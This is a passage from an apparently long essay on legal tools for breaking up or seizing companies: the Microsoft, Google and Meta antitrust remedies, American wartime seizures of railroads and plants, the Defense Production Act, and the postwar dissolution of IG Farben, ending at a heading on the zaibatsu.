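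The plan left the Windows monopoly intact. If the judge had given Windows to several companies, users and developers would probably have settled on one version again, because network effects would still have favoured the most popular one. The government hoped instead that an independent applications company would sell Office for rival operating systems, which Microsoft had little reason to help. Baxter had broken up AT&T for a similar reason, to remove a motive to exclude competitors.

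Judge Jackson took four paragraphs to explain why he ordered Microsoft split. He wrote that the company still denied breaking the law, carried on business as before and had proved untrustworthy. He added that the government had won and so deserved some say in the remedy. Microsoft offered to call twenty-three witnesses against the split. The economist Richard Schmalensee would have testified that it would triple the price of Windows, and Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, would have said that the company had "no natural lines" to divide it along. The judge declined to hear them because he thought testimony about the future was mostly guesswork and only experience could settle the dispute.

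### What the appeals court required

On 28 June 2001 the seven judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, though they rejected some of the supporting charges. They reversed the finding that it had tried to monopolize browsers, and sent back the claim that it had illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows to be decided under a different legal standard.

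The appeals court vacated the order to break up Microsoft because Judge Jackson had refused to hear evidence on disputed facts and had not explained how the split would restore competition. He had also ordered it as a remedy for three violations, of which the appeals court upheld only one. The court assigned the case to another judge because Jackson had given secret interviews to reporters while it was under way. A new judge could have corrected all these faults. Dana Hayter, a former Justice Department lawyer, told eWeek that nothing in the ruling prevented a court from ordering a split again.

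The lasting obstacle to a breakup was a test of causation. To hold Microsoft liable, the court needed to find only that the company's conduct could reasonably have helped a great deal to preserve the monopoly. It required clearer proof of a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before ordering a breakup. This stricter test makes sense if Windows would have dominated anyway, since a breakup would then take away something Microsoft had earned lawfully. But when a monopolist crushes a rival early, nobody can show what the rival would have become, so the test is hardest to meet when the illegal conduct worked best.

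The judges also noted that courts had mostly divided companies formed by mergers, such as Standard Oil. Microsoft had built most of its own products and ran them as a single company.

Another problem was time. The case had moved quickly by antitrust standards, but the first disputed conduct was already six years old, which the court said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By then, a rule against the old conduct might be useless, and a breakup would have to restore competition in a market that had changed. *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries* (Shelanski and Sidak, 2001) makes the related point that proving a company guilty does not mean the government can design a remedy that works. Baxter seems to have held the same view, because on the day he settled with AT&T he also dropped the government's thirteen-year-old case against IBM.

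### The settlement and the rise of Google

In September 2001, President George W. Bush's new administration announced that it would no longer seek a breakup. It settled with Microsoft in November, and a new judge approved most of the terms a year later. Under the settlement, Microsoft could not punish computer makers for promoting rival software, and it had to let them hide its browser. It also had to disclose the technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows. The court supervised these rules until May 2011, longer than planned, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce usable technical documentation.

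Some lawyers and historians credit the case with making room for Google. In the early 2000s most people reached Google's search engine through Internet Explorer, so Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or made Google's work badly. The rules clearly helped Google once, in 2007, when it complained that the new version of Windows favoured Microsoft's tool for searching the files on a computer, and Microsoft agreed to let users choose another. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, later said that the company lost the market for phone software because the lawsuit had distracted him, though he had an obvious reason to blame the lawsuit.

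Others argue that Google succeeded because its results were better and because anyone with a browser could use it without Microsoft's permission. The rules did not bring Netscape back, and Windows kept its hold on personal computers throughout the period. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee argued in *U.S. v. Microsoft* (2005) that the rules went further than the proven violations required, and that the harsher proposals could have hurt consumers. Schmalensee had testified for Microsoft, so their assessment is not neutral.

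Nobody can know how the decade would have gone without the lawsuit against Microsoft. The 2007 complaint about Windows Vista concerned a minor product, so it is not evidence that the settlement's rules protected Google's main business. More plausibly, Google benefited because Microsoft, under a judge's supervision and with private lawsuits still coming, had good reason not to treat Google as it had treated Netscape. If so, the lawsuit helped Google more than the terms of the settlement did.

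### Google search: why Chrome stayed

The government sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google had paid billions of dollars to browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default on their products. Search engines improve by learning from what people type and click, so rivals, which received fewer searches as a result of these deals, could not catch up.

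The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and to order the sale of its Android phone software later if other remedies failed. He refused both on 2 September 2025. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*, he found too weak a causal connection between Chrome and the harm to competition, and no proof that milder remedies would fail. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), he wrote that the government had "overreached" because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restraints.

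In Microsoft, the appeals court had asked whether the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Mehta went further and also looked at the connection between the harm and the particular business the government wanted sold. Government lawyers seeking a breakup therefore cannot simply pick the asset whose loss would weaken the company most.

Mehta instead barred Google from exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser and AI products. He ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements while they built their own systems. These rules last six years. Google may still pay to have its products placed on phones and browsers, because Mehta found that ending the payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them.

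The rise of AI assistants influenced the decision more than any other change in the market. No witness at the original trial had called them a near-term threat to search engines, but they were a central subject of the remedies hearing from the first witness onward. By then, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots such as ChatGPT for information they would once have looked up on a search engine. Mehta saw this as a reason for restraint, since new competitors might weaken Google's dominance in a way that a court order could not. He also extended the rules to Google's own assistant, Gemini, so that Google could not use the kind of contracts it had used for search to dominate the chatbot market.

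His reasons for restraint were weaker than his reasons for extending the rules. He acknowledged that no rival had taken market share from Google and that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. Restraint therefore depended on a forecast, and he wrote that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte". But many more people have used AI assistants since then, so the forecast looks better than it did in 2025.

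The conduct rules have been slow to take effect. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after the final order, Mehta was worried that the work on data and search results was taking too long (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November a technical committee told him that Google could safely supply search results to AI companies too (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The committee believed those companies could be stopped from "grounding" their chatbots in the results, meaning using the results as the factual basis for their answers.

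Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won its customers by competing fairly. The government wants the appeals court to end the payments to Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that sued alongside it say Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit will hear the appeals in January 2027.

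### Google's advertising business: code without a seam

The government had a better chance of a breakup in its second case against Google, which concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. A website uses an ad server to choose which ad fills each space, and an ad exchange runs the auction among advertisers. Google owned the leading ad server and the leading ad exchange. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally tied the two together and monopolized both markets.

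The Justice Department argued in a brief that the Chrome ruling did not apply, because Chrome was not a monopoly and had played no part in the illegal conduct, while the exchange, AdX, was both a monopoly and half of the illegal tie. It added that Google had illegally acquired its monopolies, not just maintained them as in the search case. Brinkema accepted that this made the question "arguably closer", but on 2 September 2026 she still refused to order a sale. The court unsealed her full opinion two weeks later.

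According to The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, Brinkema applied the causation test from the Microsoft case and found that lawful causes had contributed substantially to Google's position. Google had invested heavily, regulators had cleared its acquisitions, and advertisers who came for search also bought space through its exchange. Selling AdX would have left Google with most of these advantages.

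The software was also hard to separate. AdX depends on Google systems with more than 100 million lines of code, so unlike the subsidiaries of Standard Oil and the Bell System, it could not run on its own until someone rebuilt much of it. Software migrations of comparable size had taken five to eight years, whereas Google could comply with the conduct rules within fifteen months. The government also never named a suitable buyer.

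That reasoning gives a dominant company an incentive to merge its products' code. Google launched AdX in 2009, a year after buying the company behind its ad server, and combined the two products in 2018. A court that refuses a breakup because the pieces are now entangled may reward the company for entangling them, even if it had good engineering reasons. But the customers who would suffer from a failed separation had broken no law. A judge could reduce the problem only by acting before the company combined the products.

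Brinkema ordered Google to stop tying the products and to let rival ad servers receive bids from AdX on equal terms. Websites will be able to set different minimum prices for different exchanges, which Google had prevented. The government's expert estimated that this change alone would cut AdX's fee from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent. A monitor with access to Google's staff and source code will check compliance for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen.

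Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, argues that the two Google rulings together change very little. Some of the rules do forbid things Google had already given up. Brinkema banned Google from giving its exchange the first or last chance to bid, but AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* notes that Google no longer does either. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European Commission, which fined Google over its advertising business in 2025, thinks only a sale of part of the business would remove the conflict of interest. Brinkema answered that distrust of Google "alone" could not justify a breakup, because courts presume that companies will obey their orders and can punish them if they do not.

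In October 2026 Google and the Justice Department filed competing drafts of the final order. They agreed on the main rules but not on the timetable or on who should nominate the monitor. The government wanted AdX connected to an independent bidding system within six months, and Google wanted twelve. By mid-November Brinkema had not signed an order, so none of the rules had taken effect. Google has said it will appeal the finding that it broke the law. It also plans to ask a New York court to postpone an April 2027 trial of private claims until the appeal is over.

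### Meta: a market that moved before the verdict

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014 without opposition from regulators. The FTC said Facebook had bought its most dangerous competitors to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. The case avoided some of the problems with breaking up Microsoft, because Instagram and WhatsApp had once been independent and the purchases were themselves the alleged offence.

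The FTC lost its case against Meta because the market had changed by the time the court ruled. Judge James Boasberg found on 18 November 2025, after a trial that ended in May, that Meta did not hold a monopoly. By then people used Facebook and Instagram mostly to watch videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok and YouTube. Meta said in a brief that posts from friends make up less than 15 per cent of what users see in Facebook's main feed and 5 per cent on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). But Meta decides what its feeds show, and the figures do not prove that TikTok can replace Facebook for someone who wants news of relatives. In Meta's case the new competition came from short videos, not from AI assistants.

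The FTC has appealed. Its main argument, as summarized in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026), is that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial. Under his approach, a company can hold a monopoly for years and escape a breakup because the market changed before trial, while under the FTC's, a court could break up a company that no longer dominates its market. Boasberg's approach suits a remedy meant to restore competition, because there is nothing to restore if competition has already returned. But it leaves private damages claims as the only deterrent to buying rivals, and it favours defendants that can prolong a lawsuit.

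The D.C. Circuit also scheduled the Meta appeal for January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 23 November 2026). After the Chrome decision, the think tank ITIF (2025), which opposes breaking up technology companies, had predicted that the government would fail to break up Meta or Google's advertising business even if it proved its case. ITIF was right about the advertising business, and the Meta case never reached the question of a remedy. The government's monopolization trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

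## Taking temporary possession in wartime

Antitrust suits take years, but a government at war may need a company's output within weeks. It can then take possession of the business, giving the orders while the owners keep their title and usually receive a guaranteed return. Unlike expropriation, this only suspends the owners' rights until the emergency is over. The United States took possession of its railroads in 1917 and of dozens of plants during the Second World War.

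### The railroads, 1917–1920

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroad companies tried to coordinate traffic through a committee of their own executives. The committee could not force a company to give up freight to a competitor, and the antitrust laws discouraged the companies from pooling their cars and income. By winter, long lines of loaded freight cars were waiting outside the Atlantic ports. The Interstate Commerce Commission advised the government either to take over the railroads or to let them operate as one system by suspending most antitrust laws (Financial History, 2024).

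President Woodrow Wilson announced the takeover on 26 December 1917. He relied on a provision in an army budget act of August 1916 that allowed the president to take possession of transport systems in wartime. Congress had passed it before the country entered the war, so Wilson did not need a new law or a court order.

Congress (1918) settled the owners' terms three months later in the Federal Control Act. For each year of federal control, a railroad could receive up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything the railroad earned above that and covered any shortfall. Critics thought the payments too generous because those three years included a boom in war orders from Europe. A company that rejected the offer could still draw up to 90 per cent of the estimated sum while it took its claim to a board of referees and then to the Court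 of Claims. The government had to return the property in about the condition in which it had taken it. During federal control, no railroad could raise its usual dividend without the president's approval. The owners also lost their say over investment, because the president could order a railroad to build new track and charge it for the work.

Wilson put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. In May 1918 McAdoo removed the railroads' presidents from operations and appointed a federal manager for each line, usually one of its own senior officers, who then answered only to the government. His staff cut duplicate passenger trains and sent freight by the most direct route, regardless of who owned the track. They also ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 locomotives for $380 million, according to *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*. The congestion cleared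 during 1918.

Federal control of the railroads cost the Treasury more than $1 billion. McAdoo had raised wages sharply, and a 25 per cent increase in freight rates did not cover the cost. Opponents of public ownership took the loss as proof that the government could not run a business. But rates had risen much less than other prices, so the loss was partly a subsidy to shippers, and private managers with the same wage bill would have wanted higher rates too. *USRA and Utah Railroads* reports that the industry's net income fell by almost 67 per cent in 1919–20, leaving a return on assets of about 3 per cent, half the regulators' target.

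### The defeat of the Plumb Plan

McAdoo asked Congress in December 1918 to continue federal control for five years so that the public could judge it in peacetime, but Congress did not agree. The railroad unions wanted to go further and backed a plan by their lawyer, Glenn Plumb. Under the plan, the government would buy the lines with bonds and lease them to a corporation whose board would have equal numbers of representatives of the public, the managers and the workers. Workers would share any surplus with the government.

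Few people outside the labour movement supported the plan. It would have required the government to borrow many billions of dollars just after an expensive war, and opponents could easily call it Bolshevism in 1919, a year of strikes. Shippers associated federal control with higher rates and lost services.

The law also favoured the owners. The Federal Control Act was explicitly emergency legislation and required the government to return the lines within twenty-one months of a peace treaty. Plumb's supporters needed a new law to prevent this. Andrew Jackson had had a similar advantage against the Second Bank, whose charter was due to expire.

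Wilson returned the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920, seven months after the telephone companies got their lines back. The *Transportation Act of 1920*, which provided for the return, also put the railroads under much tighter regulation. They now needed the Interstate Commerce Commission's permission to build or abandon a line, and they had to hand over part of any earnings above 6 per cent to help weaker companies.

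The federal government also kept the power to take the railroads again. President Franklin Roosevelt took them in December 1943, when the railroad unions threatened to strike, and President Harry Truman took them in 1946 and 1950. Truman still relied on the 1916 provision in 1950, so the power easily passes the twenty-year test for a lasting reassertion.

### Bayonets at North American, a chairman carried out of Ward's

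Workers at North American Aviation's military aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, went on strike over pay on 5 June 1941, while a federal board was still mediating the dispute. Germany had not yet invaded the Soviet Union, and officials suspected the strike's Communist leaders of trying to hold up aid to Britain. The national union condemned the strike. On 9 June Roosevelt ordered the Army to take the plant. About 2,500 soldiers with fixed bayonets drove off the pickets, and production soon resumed under the company's own managers. The workers later received a raise, and the Army left in early July.

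The United States was not at war, and no statute clearly authorized the seizure. Attorney General Robert Jackson defended it as an exercise of the president's own constitutional duties. Eleven years later, as a Supreme Court justice, he had to reconsider whether the president had that power.

At Montgomery Ward, a Chicago mail-order and department store company, it was management that defied the government. The War Labor Board, the wartime agency that settled labour disputes, ordered the company to extend a union contract, and its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused. When the workers struck in April 1944, Roosevelt told the secretary of commerce to take over the Chicago premises. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him into the street, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of it.

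The government withdrew within two weeks, but Avery went on defying the Board, and in December the Army seized the company's properties in seven cities. A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that the president had no authority to seize a retailer, because the law covered only production. An appeals court reversed the ruling, but the government returned the business before the Supreme Court could decide. Ward's was a weak case for wartime seizure, because a shop selling clothes and farm tools matters much less to a war than an aircraft factory does.

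### Why most seizures concerned labour

The government rarely needed to seize a plant to get weapons made. War contracts paid well, so most companies wanted them, and officials could withhold steel or copper from a company that refused. They had no comparable way to make either side accept a ruling in a labour dispute, because the War Labor Board could not enforce its own decisions. Once the government had seized a plant, the president could ask striking workers to return to work for their country instead of for their employer. If the employer had defied the Board, federal officials could impose the Board's terms.

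Congress wrote this practice into law in June 1943 by passing the Smith–Connally Act over Roosevelt's veto. The act also made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized plant. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* reports that the bill's sponsors were responding to 1,200 strikes between December 1941 and late summer 1942, and that both unions and industrialists thought it would worsen labor relations or give the president too much power.

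Managers usually stayed because the government wanted output and had nobody else who knew the plant. Roosevelt told the secretary of war in one seizure order to let the management carry on "to the maximum degree possible", and repeated the phrase in another. Few of the officers sent to these plants had to run them, despite the title of *Industrialists in olive drab* (1999), a history of the seizures by John Ohly, a War Department official during the war. But at S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery maker whose president rejected a Board ruling in 1942, the Army had to bring in another company to run the plant.

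In 1951 the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the Pewee Coal Company's property when it seized the coal mines in 1943, even though such seizures could look like a formality, with the same managers in their offices and a flag over the gate. The government therefore owed the company for losses that arose from a War Labor Board ruling on workers' pay.

### Enemy owners lost their title

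The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let the government take property in the United States that belonged to people in enemy countries. Unlike the railroads' shareholders, these owners had no guaranteed return. At first the Alien Property Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, held the property as a trustee would, but in 1918 Congress allowed him to sell it and to seize German patents outright.

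In December 1918 Palmer auctioned the American business of the German drug and dye maker Bayer. Sterling Products, an American medicine company, bought it for $5.3 million and acquired the Bayer name in the United States. The German company regained full use of its name there only in 1994, three-quarters of a century after the war, when it paid $1 billion for the business that owned the name.

Palmer's office sold about 4,500 German chemical patents for $250,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a new private company that licensed them to American manufacturers. The Foundation's president was Francis Garvan, who had worked for Palmer and then succeeded him as Custodian. A later administration sued to undo the sale, alleging that officials had conspired to give the patents away, but the Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926. The government could point to a public purpose, since the Foundation licensed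 widely and funded chemical research, but the low price and Garvan's two jobs made the suspicion reasonable.

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) measures what the German patents did for American chemistry, using nearly 130,000 chemical inventions in about 7,200 narrow technical fields. American firms had received licences to the patents in 336 of those fields. After the war, patenting by Americans grew by 20 per cent more in the licensed fields than in the others, though the full gain took most of a decade to appear. This comparison rules out explanations that affected the whole industry, such as its general growth in the 1920s, but it is less secure against influences that favoured particular fields, such as the new tariffs on imported dyes.

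Baten, Bianchi and Moser tested whether seizing patents also discourages the inventors who lose them. They found that invention in Germany rose by 28 per cent in fields where Americans had licensed seized German patents, relative to other fields. But because they compared fields, they could not detect a general loss of confidence that made Germans invent less in all of them.

### The steel mills and the limit on presidents

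In the winter of 1951–52, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. A federal board recommended a raise, but the companies refused to pay it unless the government let them increase prices by more than officials thought fair. On 8 April 1952, hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

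The Smith–Connally Act had expired, and Truman cited no statute. He argued that steel was essential to the troops in Korea and that the president's constitutional powers were enough to seize the mills. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 gave him a lawful alternative, which was to seek a court order delaying the strike for eighty days. But the union had already postponed the strike for longer than that at his request, and he thought it unfair to make the workers wait again.

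The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a seizure power and decided against it. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, listed earlier presidents who had acted in emergencies without waiting for Congress. He also pointed out that Truman had twice reported the seizure to Congress and promised to follow its decision, and that Congress had done nothing.

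Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority but wrote separately, and courts now rely on his opinion more than on Black's. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has decided:

- A president who acts with Congress's authorization, express or implied, has the most power, because he can use his own and everything Congress can delegate.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
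- A president who acts against the will of Congress has power at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the matter.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and had set conditions for seizures that Truman had not met. Government lawyers quoted his defence of the North American seizure against him. He replied that the earlier case differed because that company was bound by direct contracts with the government, and that a judge need not follow what he had argued as an advocate.

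After the ruling, the workers struck for fifty-three days. The judgment restricts a president acting alone, but Congress can still authorize seizures, and some existing laws do. The 1916 provision on wartime transport remains in force, and a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders.

### What remains of the Defense Production Act

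Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War, modelling much of it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. According to Levin's congressional testimony (2025), the Act's original seven titles included powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, and settle labour disputes. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, so the Act no longer allows the government to take possession of a company.

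Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the president make companies accept orders that promote the national defense and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison. Title III provides loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII lets the government demand information from businesses, make voluntary agreements with them and block some corporate transactions.

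Under a Title I order, the company's managers stay in charge and the government pays for what they deliver, so the owners lose much less than they would if the government took possession. The government also gets much less control. It can require the company to fill its order first, but it cannot replace the managers or decide everything else the company makes, and lawyers disagree about how far such an order could apply to an AI developer.

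Presidents have used the Act for purposes as different as missiles and baby formula. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that President Donald Trump invoked it in June 2026 to let weapons makers plan together. In October his administration said it would use the Act's funding to increase fuel refining. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense until the Act became a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. His complaint applies best to the spending powers, because companies take subsidies willingly and few will challenge them in court.

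Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least fifty-three times since 1950. It lapsed for several months in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September 2026 as part of a stopgap budget law, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. A company that wanted to escape Title I would therefore only have to persuade Congress to let it expire, rather than repeal it.

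## Dissolution by an occupying power: IG Farben and the zaibatsu

An occupying power can dissolve a company by military order, because the country's government has surrendered and the owners have no independent court to appeal to. Unlike temporary possession in wartime, dissolution ends the company. After the Second World War the Allies dissolved IG Farben, Germany's largest company. In Japan the Americans dissolved the zaibatsu, business groups that families controlled through holding companies. In both countries the occupiers carried out only part of their sweeping original plans.

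### What the occupiers wanted to dissolve

Germany's big chemical firms had worked together in cartels since 1904. German law let any member leave a cartel at will, so no firm dared to give up its own sales force or brand name. In 1925 BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and several smaller firms solved this problem by merging into IG Farben. According to *Competition and Innovation* (Poege 2022), Farben accounted for 5.8 per cent of all patents by German inventors, about three times the Bell System's share of American ones.

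Farben and its affiliates made much of the synthetic fuel and rubber that let Germany fight without imports. From 1941 it built a rubber and fuel plant near the Auschwitz concentration camp and paid the SS for prisoners to work on it. By several estimates, more than 20,000 of them died, and the plant was still unfinished when the Germans abandoned it. Another company in the Farben group supplied Zyklon B, the pesticide the SS used to murder more than a million people at Auschwitz and other camps.

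Many American officials believed that companies like Farben had put Hitler in power. Crane (2023), in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, quotes Senator Harley Kilgore's view that the cartels' money and influence had made the Nazi seizure of power possible. Farben did give the Nazis 400,000 Reichsmarks in February 1933, but Hitler was already chancellor. The company does not seem to have dictated to the regime later, either. Streb explains in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* that natural rubber was so cheap that Farben needed guaranteed prices and sales before it would make the synthetic kind. Still, Farben was a willing and well-paid partner of the Nazi state, which gave the Allies reason enough to fear what another German government might do with the company.

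Japan's four largest zaibatsu were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. In each, the family's holding company chose the directors of the main subsidiaries, which controlled further companies. Eleanor Hadley, an American economist on the occupation's staff in 1946 and 1947, writes in *Antitrust in Japan* (1970) that the four groups held about 10 per cent of the capital of all Japanese companies in 1937 and almost 25 per cent at the end of the war. In finance they held about half.

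The zaibatsu probably did not drive Japan to war. Nationalists hated them, and in 1932 an extremist murdered the head of Mitsui. The American planners argued that the zaibatsu had contributed indirectly, because a few rich families had kept wages low and the home market small, which made foreign conquest more attractive.

### Seizing Farben and trying its executives

On 30 November 1945 the Allied Control Council, through which the four occupying powers governed Germany together, passed *Law No. 9*, which seized everything Farben owned or controlled in Germany and gave the Council legal title to it. Farben's shareholders had no hearing. The stated reason for the seizure was that Farben had "knowingly and prominently" built up Germany's war potential. *Two New Laws* (1945), a wire report from Berlin in the Ashburton Guardian, put the number of plants at 300. The law required a committee of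 the four powers to hand over some plants as reparations, destroy those built only for war and spread the ownership of the rest.

From August 1947 to July 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried twenty-three Farben executives. The judges acquitted all of them of planning aggressive war but convicted thirteen of other crimes, some for plundering chemical companies in occupied countries and others for using slave labour, mainly at Auschwitz. The sentences ran from eighteen months to eight years, including time already spent in custody. One judge, Paul Hebert, thought the whole managing board shared the guilt for slave labour.

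All thirteen convicted defendants were free by early 1951. Fritz ter Meer, who had been sentenced to seven years, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956, and Carl Wurster, who had been acquitted, led BASF from 1952. The acquittals on the charge of aggressive war weakened the moral case made in Law No. 9, but the seizure did not depend on a verdict and stayed in force.

### From seventy-five companies to three

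The occupation divided Farben at once, though only provisionally, because each power ran the plants in its own zone. Bayer's main plant at Leverkusen was in the British zone, Hoechst near Frankfurt was in the American zone, and BASF's plant at Ludwigshafen was in the French zone. The Soviets dismantled some of the plants in their zone and turned others into state enterprises.

The Americans wanted to go much further. Their military government's Decartelization Branch employed ninety-four lawyers and investigators at its peak. In August 1948 the joint British and American control office gave a panel of German businessmen lists of proposed companies and told it to keep each one as small as possible. Historians disagree about the target number of companies. Müller's *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* cites a German memorandum from that month that put it at about seventy-five,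 and notes that other accounts say fifty.

The Americans would not let German politicians take part, to keep political interests out of what they presented as a technical job. This shut out Ludwig Erhard, the economics director in the British and American zones, whose advisers disliked monopolies as much as the Americans did, and left the work to businessmen who disagreed with the plan. The panel's chairman, Hermann Bücher, had been a close friend of Farben's founder, Carl Bosch, and another member was deputy director at Leverkusen. Bücher wrote privately that he had taken the post to do "everything I can to prevent what he has built up from falling apart".

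The panel first asked for more time, arguing that Germany's new currency had made the companies' accounts unreliable. The control office agreed, and the panel used the time to study each plant and change its test. It now looked for the largest plant that nobody could divide, rather than asking how small a viable company could be. It decided that this plant was Leverkusen and that the other companies had to be big enough to compete with it. By the spring of 1950 the panel was planning three large companies. Managers of several smaller plants asked for independence, pointing out that they had run their own firms before the merger, but the panel doubted that they could afford modern research.

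Rivalry among the Allies helped the panel. According to Time's *The Heirs of I. G. Farben*, the British and French wanted sizable successor companies, and the French also hoped to absorb some plants near their border. Müller found that French officials would rather have influence over one powerful company, BASF, than over many small ones. In return for minority shareholdings, France agreed with the Germans to resist further American demands.

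American opinion was also changing. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, rejected plans to break up other German companies because he wanted Germany "off the back of the American taxpayer". The Decartelization Branch had identified seventy more targets but had lost most of its staff by 1949, and Crane counts Farben as its only major success. James Martin, who resigned as its chief in 1947, accused American corporations of protecting their old German business partners, which Clay denied. John Stedman, secretary to an official inquiry, blamed the programme's limited results on confusion over its purpose, German indifference, weak British and French support, and American officials who disliked antitrust law at home. Stedman's explanation is more convincing because Clay had good reason to want German factories working even if no American company had asked him to protect them.

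Bayer, Hoechst and BASF became separate companies between December 1951 and January 1952, along with about a dozen smaller ones. Farben's shareholders received shares in the successors in proportion to their holdings, as Standard Oil's had. Law No. 9 had taken their title, but they kept much of their property in the west. Farben survived as a company in liquidation until 2012.

### Whether the breakup helped invention

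Poege used the breakup to test whether competition encourages invention. He studied 135 classes of chemical technology, because Farben had dominated some and barely touched others. He measured concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the patents in a class and adding the results, so that a complete monopoly scores 10,000. He calculated each class's score for 1925–39 twice, once with Farben as a single company and once as if the breakup had already happened. Farben had filed its patents under its own name, so he mostly used the inventors' addresses to match each patent to a successor.

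The breakup cut the score for indigo-based dyes from 5,910 to 1,582, but the score for drug development fell only from 253 to 107. Patenting followed similar trends before the war in the classes the breakup later affected and in those it did not, but after 1952 it grew much faster in the affected classes. Poege estimates that a 200-point fall in the score raised patenting by 77 per cent relative to a class with no fall, or about thirty-six more patents per class each year. He gave more weight to patents whose wording was closer to later patents than to earlier ones, a sign that others had built on them.

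Most of the increase came from companies outside the Farben group. The same fall in concentration raises these companies' patenting by about 60 per cent. Poege attributes this to the successors beginning to invent more and other firms building on their ideas. In a sample of 355 firms, those that worked in the same technologies as Farben gained more clearly than those that sold the same products.

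Poege's results hold up when he adjusts for bomb damage, Allied dismantling and the loss of the east. He also found an increase when he used only the split of Farben's inventions among the western zones, whose borders had nothing to do with which technologies were promising. The zones had run their plants separately since 1945, but the gains came only after 1952. Poege takes the delay as a sign that the war and its aftermath did not cause them. But if separation helped invention, some benefit might have appeared earlier. One possible explanation is that the plants were not really competing yet. Stedman wrote in 1950 that the 1945 breakup was "largely theoretical" and that the units were working together more closely than before.

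The size of the effect also calls for some caution. It is about four times what Watzinger and Schnitzer found after the breakup of the Bell System, though the two studies measure the change differently. Plastics and synthetic fibres boomed everywhere in the 1950s, and Farben had been strong in both. Poege still found an effect when he left plastics out, but he could not rule out every influence of this kind.

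The three large successors probably competed less than these figures suggest. Müller describes a tacit division of labour among them and continuing agreements between their boards. Poege found that they kept patenting in the same broad fields, but that the content of their patents grew less alike. They may have been competing to solve the same problems in different ways, or avoiding competition with each other. Ederer's (2021) *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"* lists new suppliers and lower prices among the findings of an earlier version of Poege's study, which fits better with rivalry.

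### Selling the families' shares

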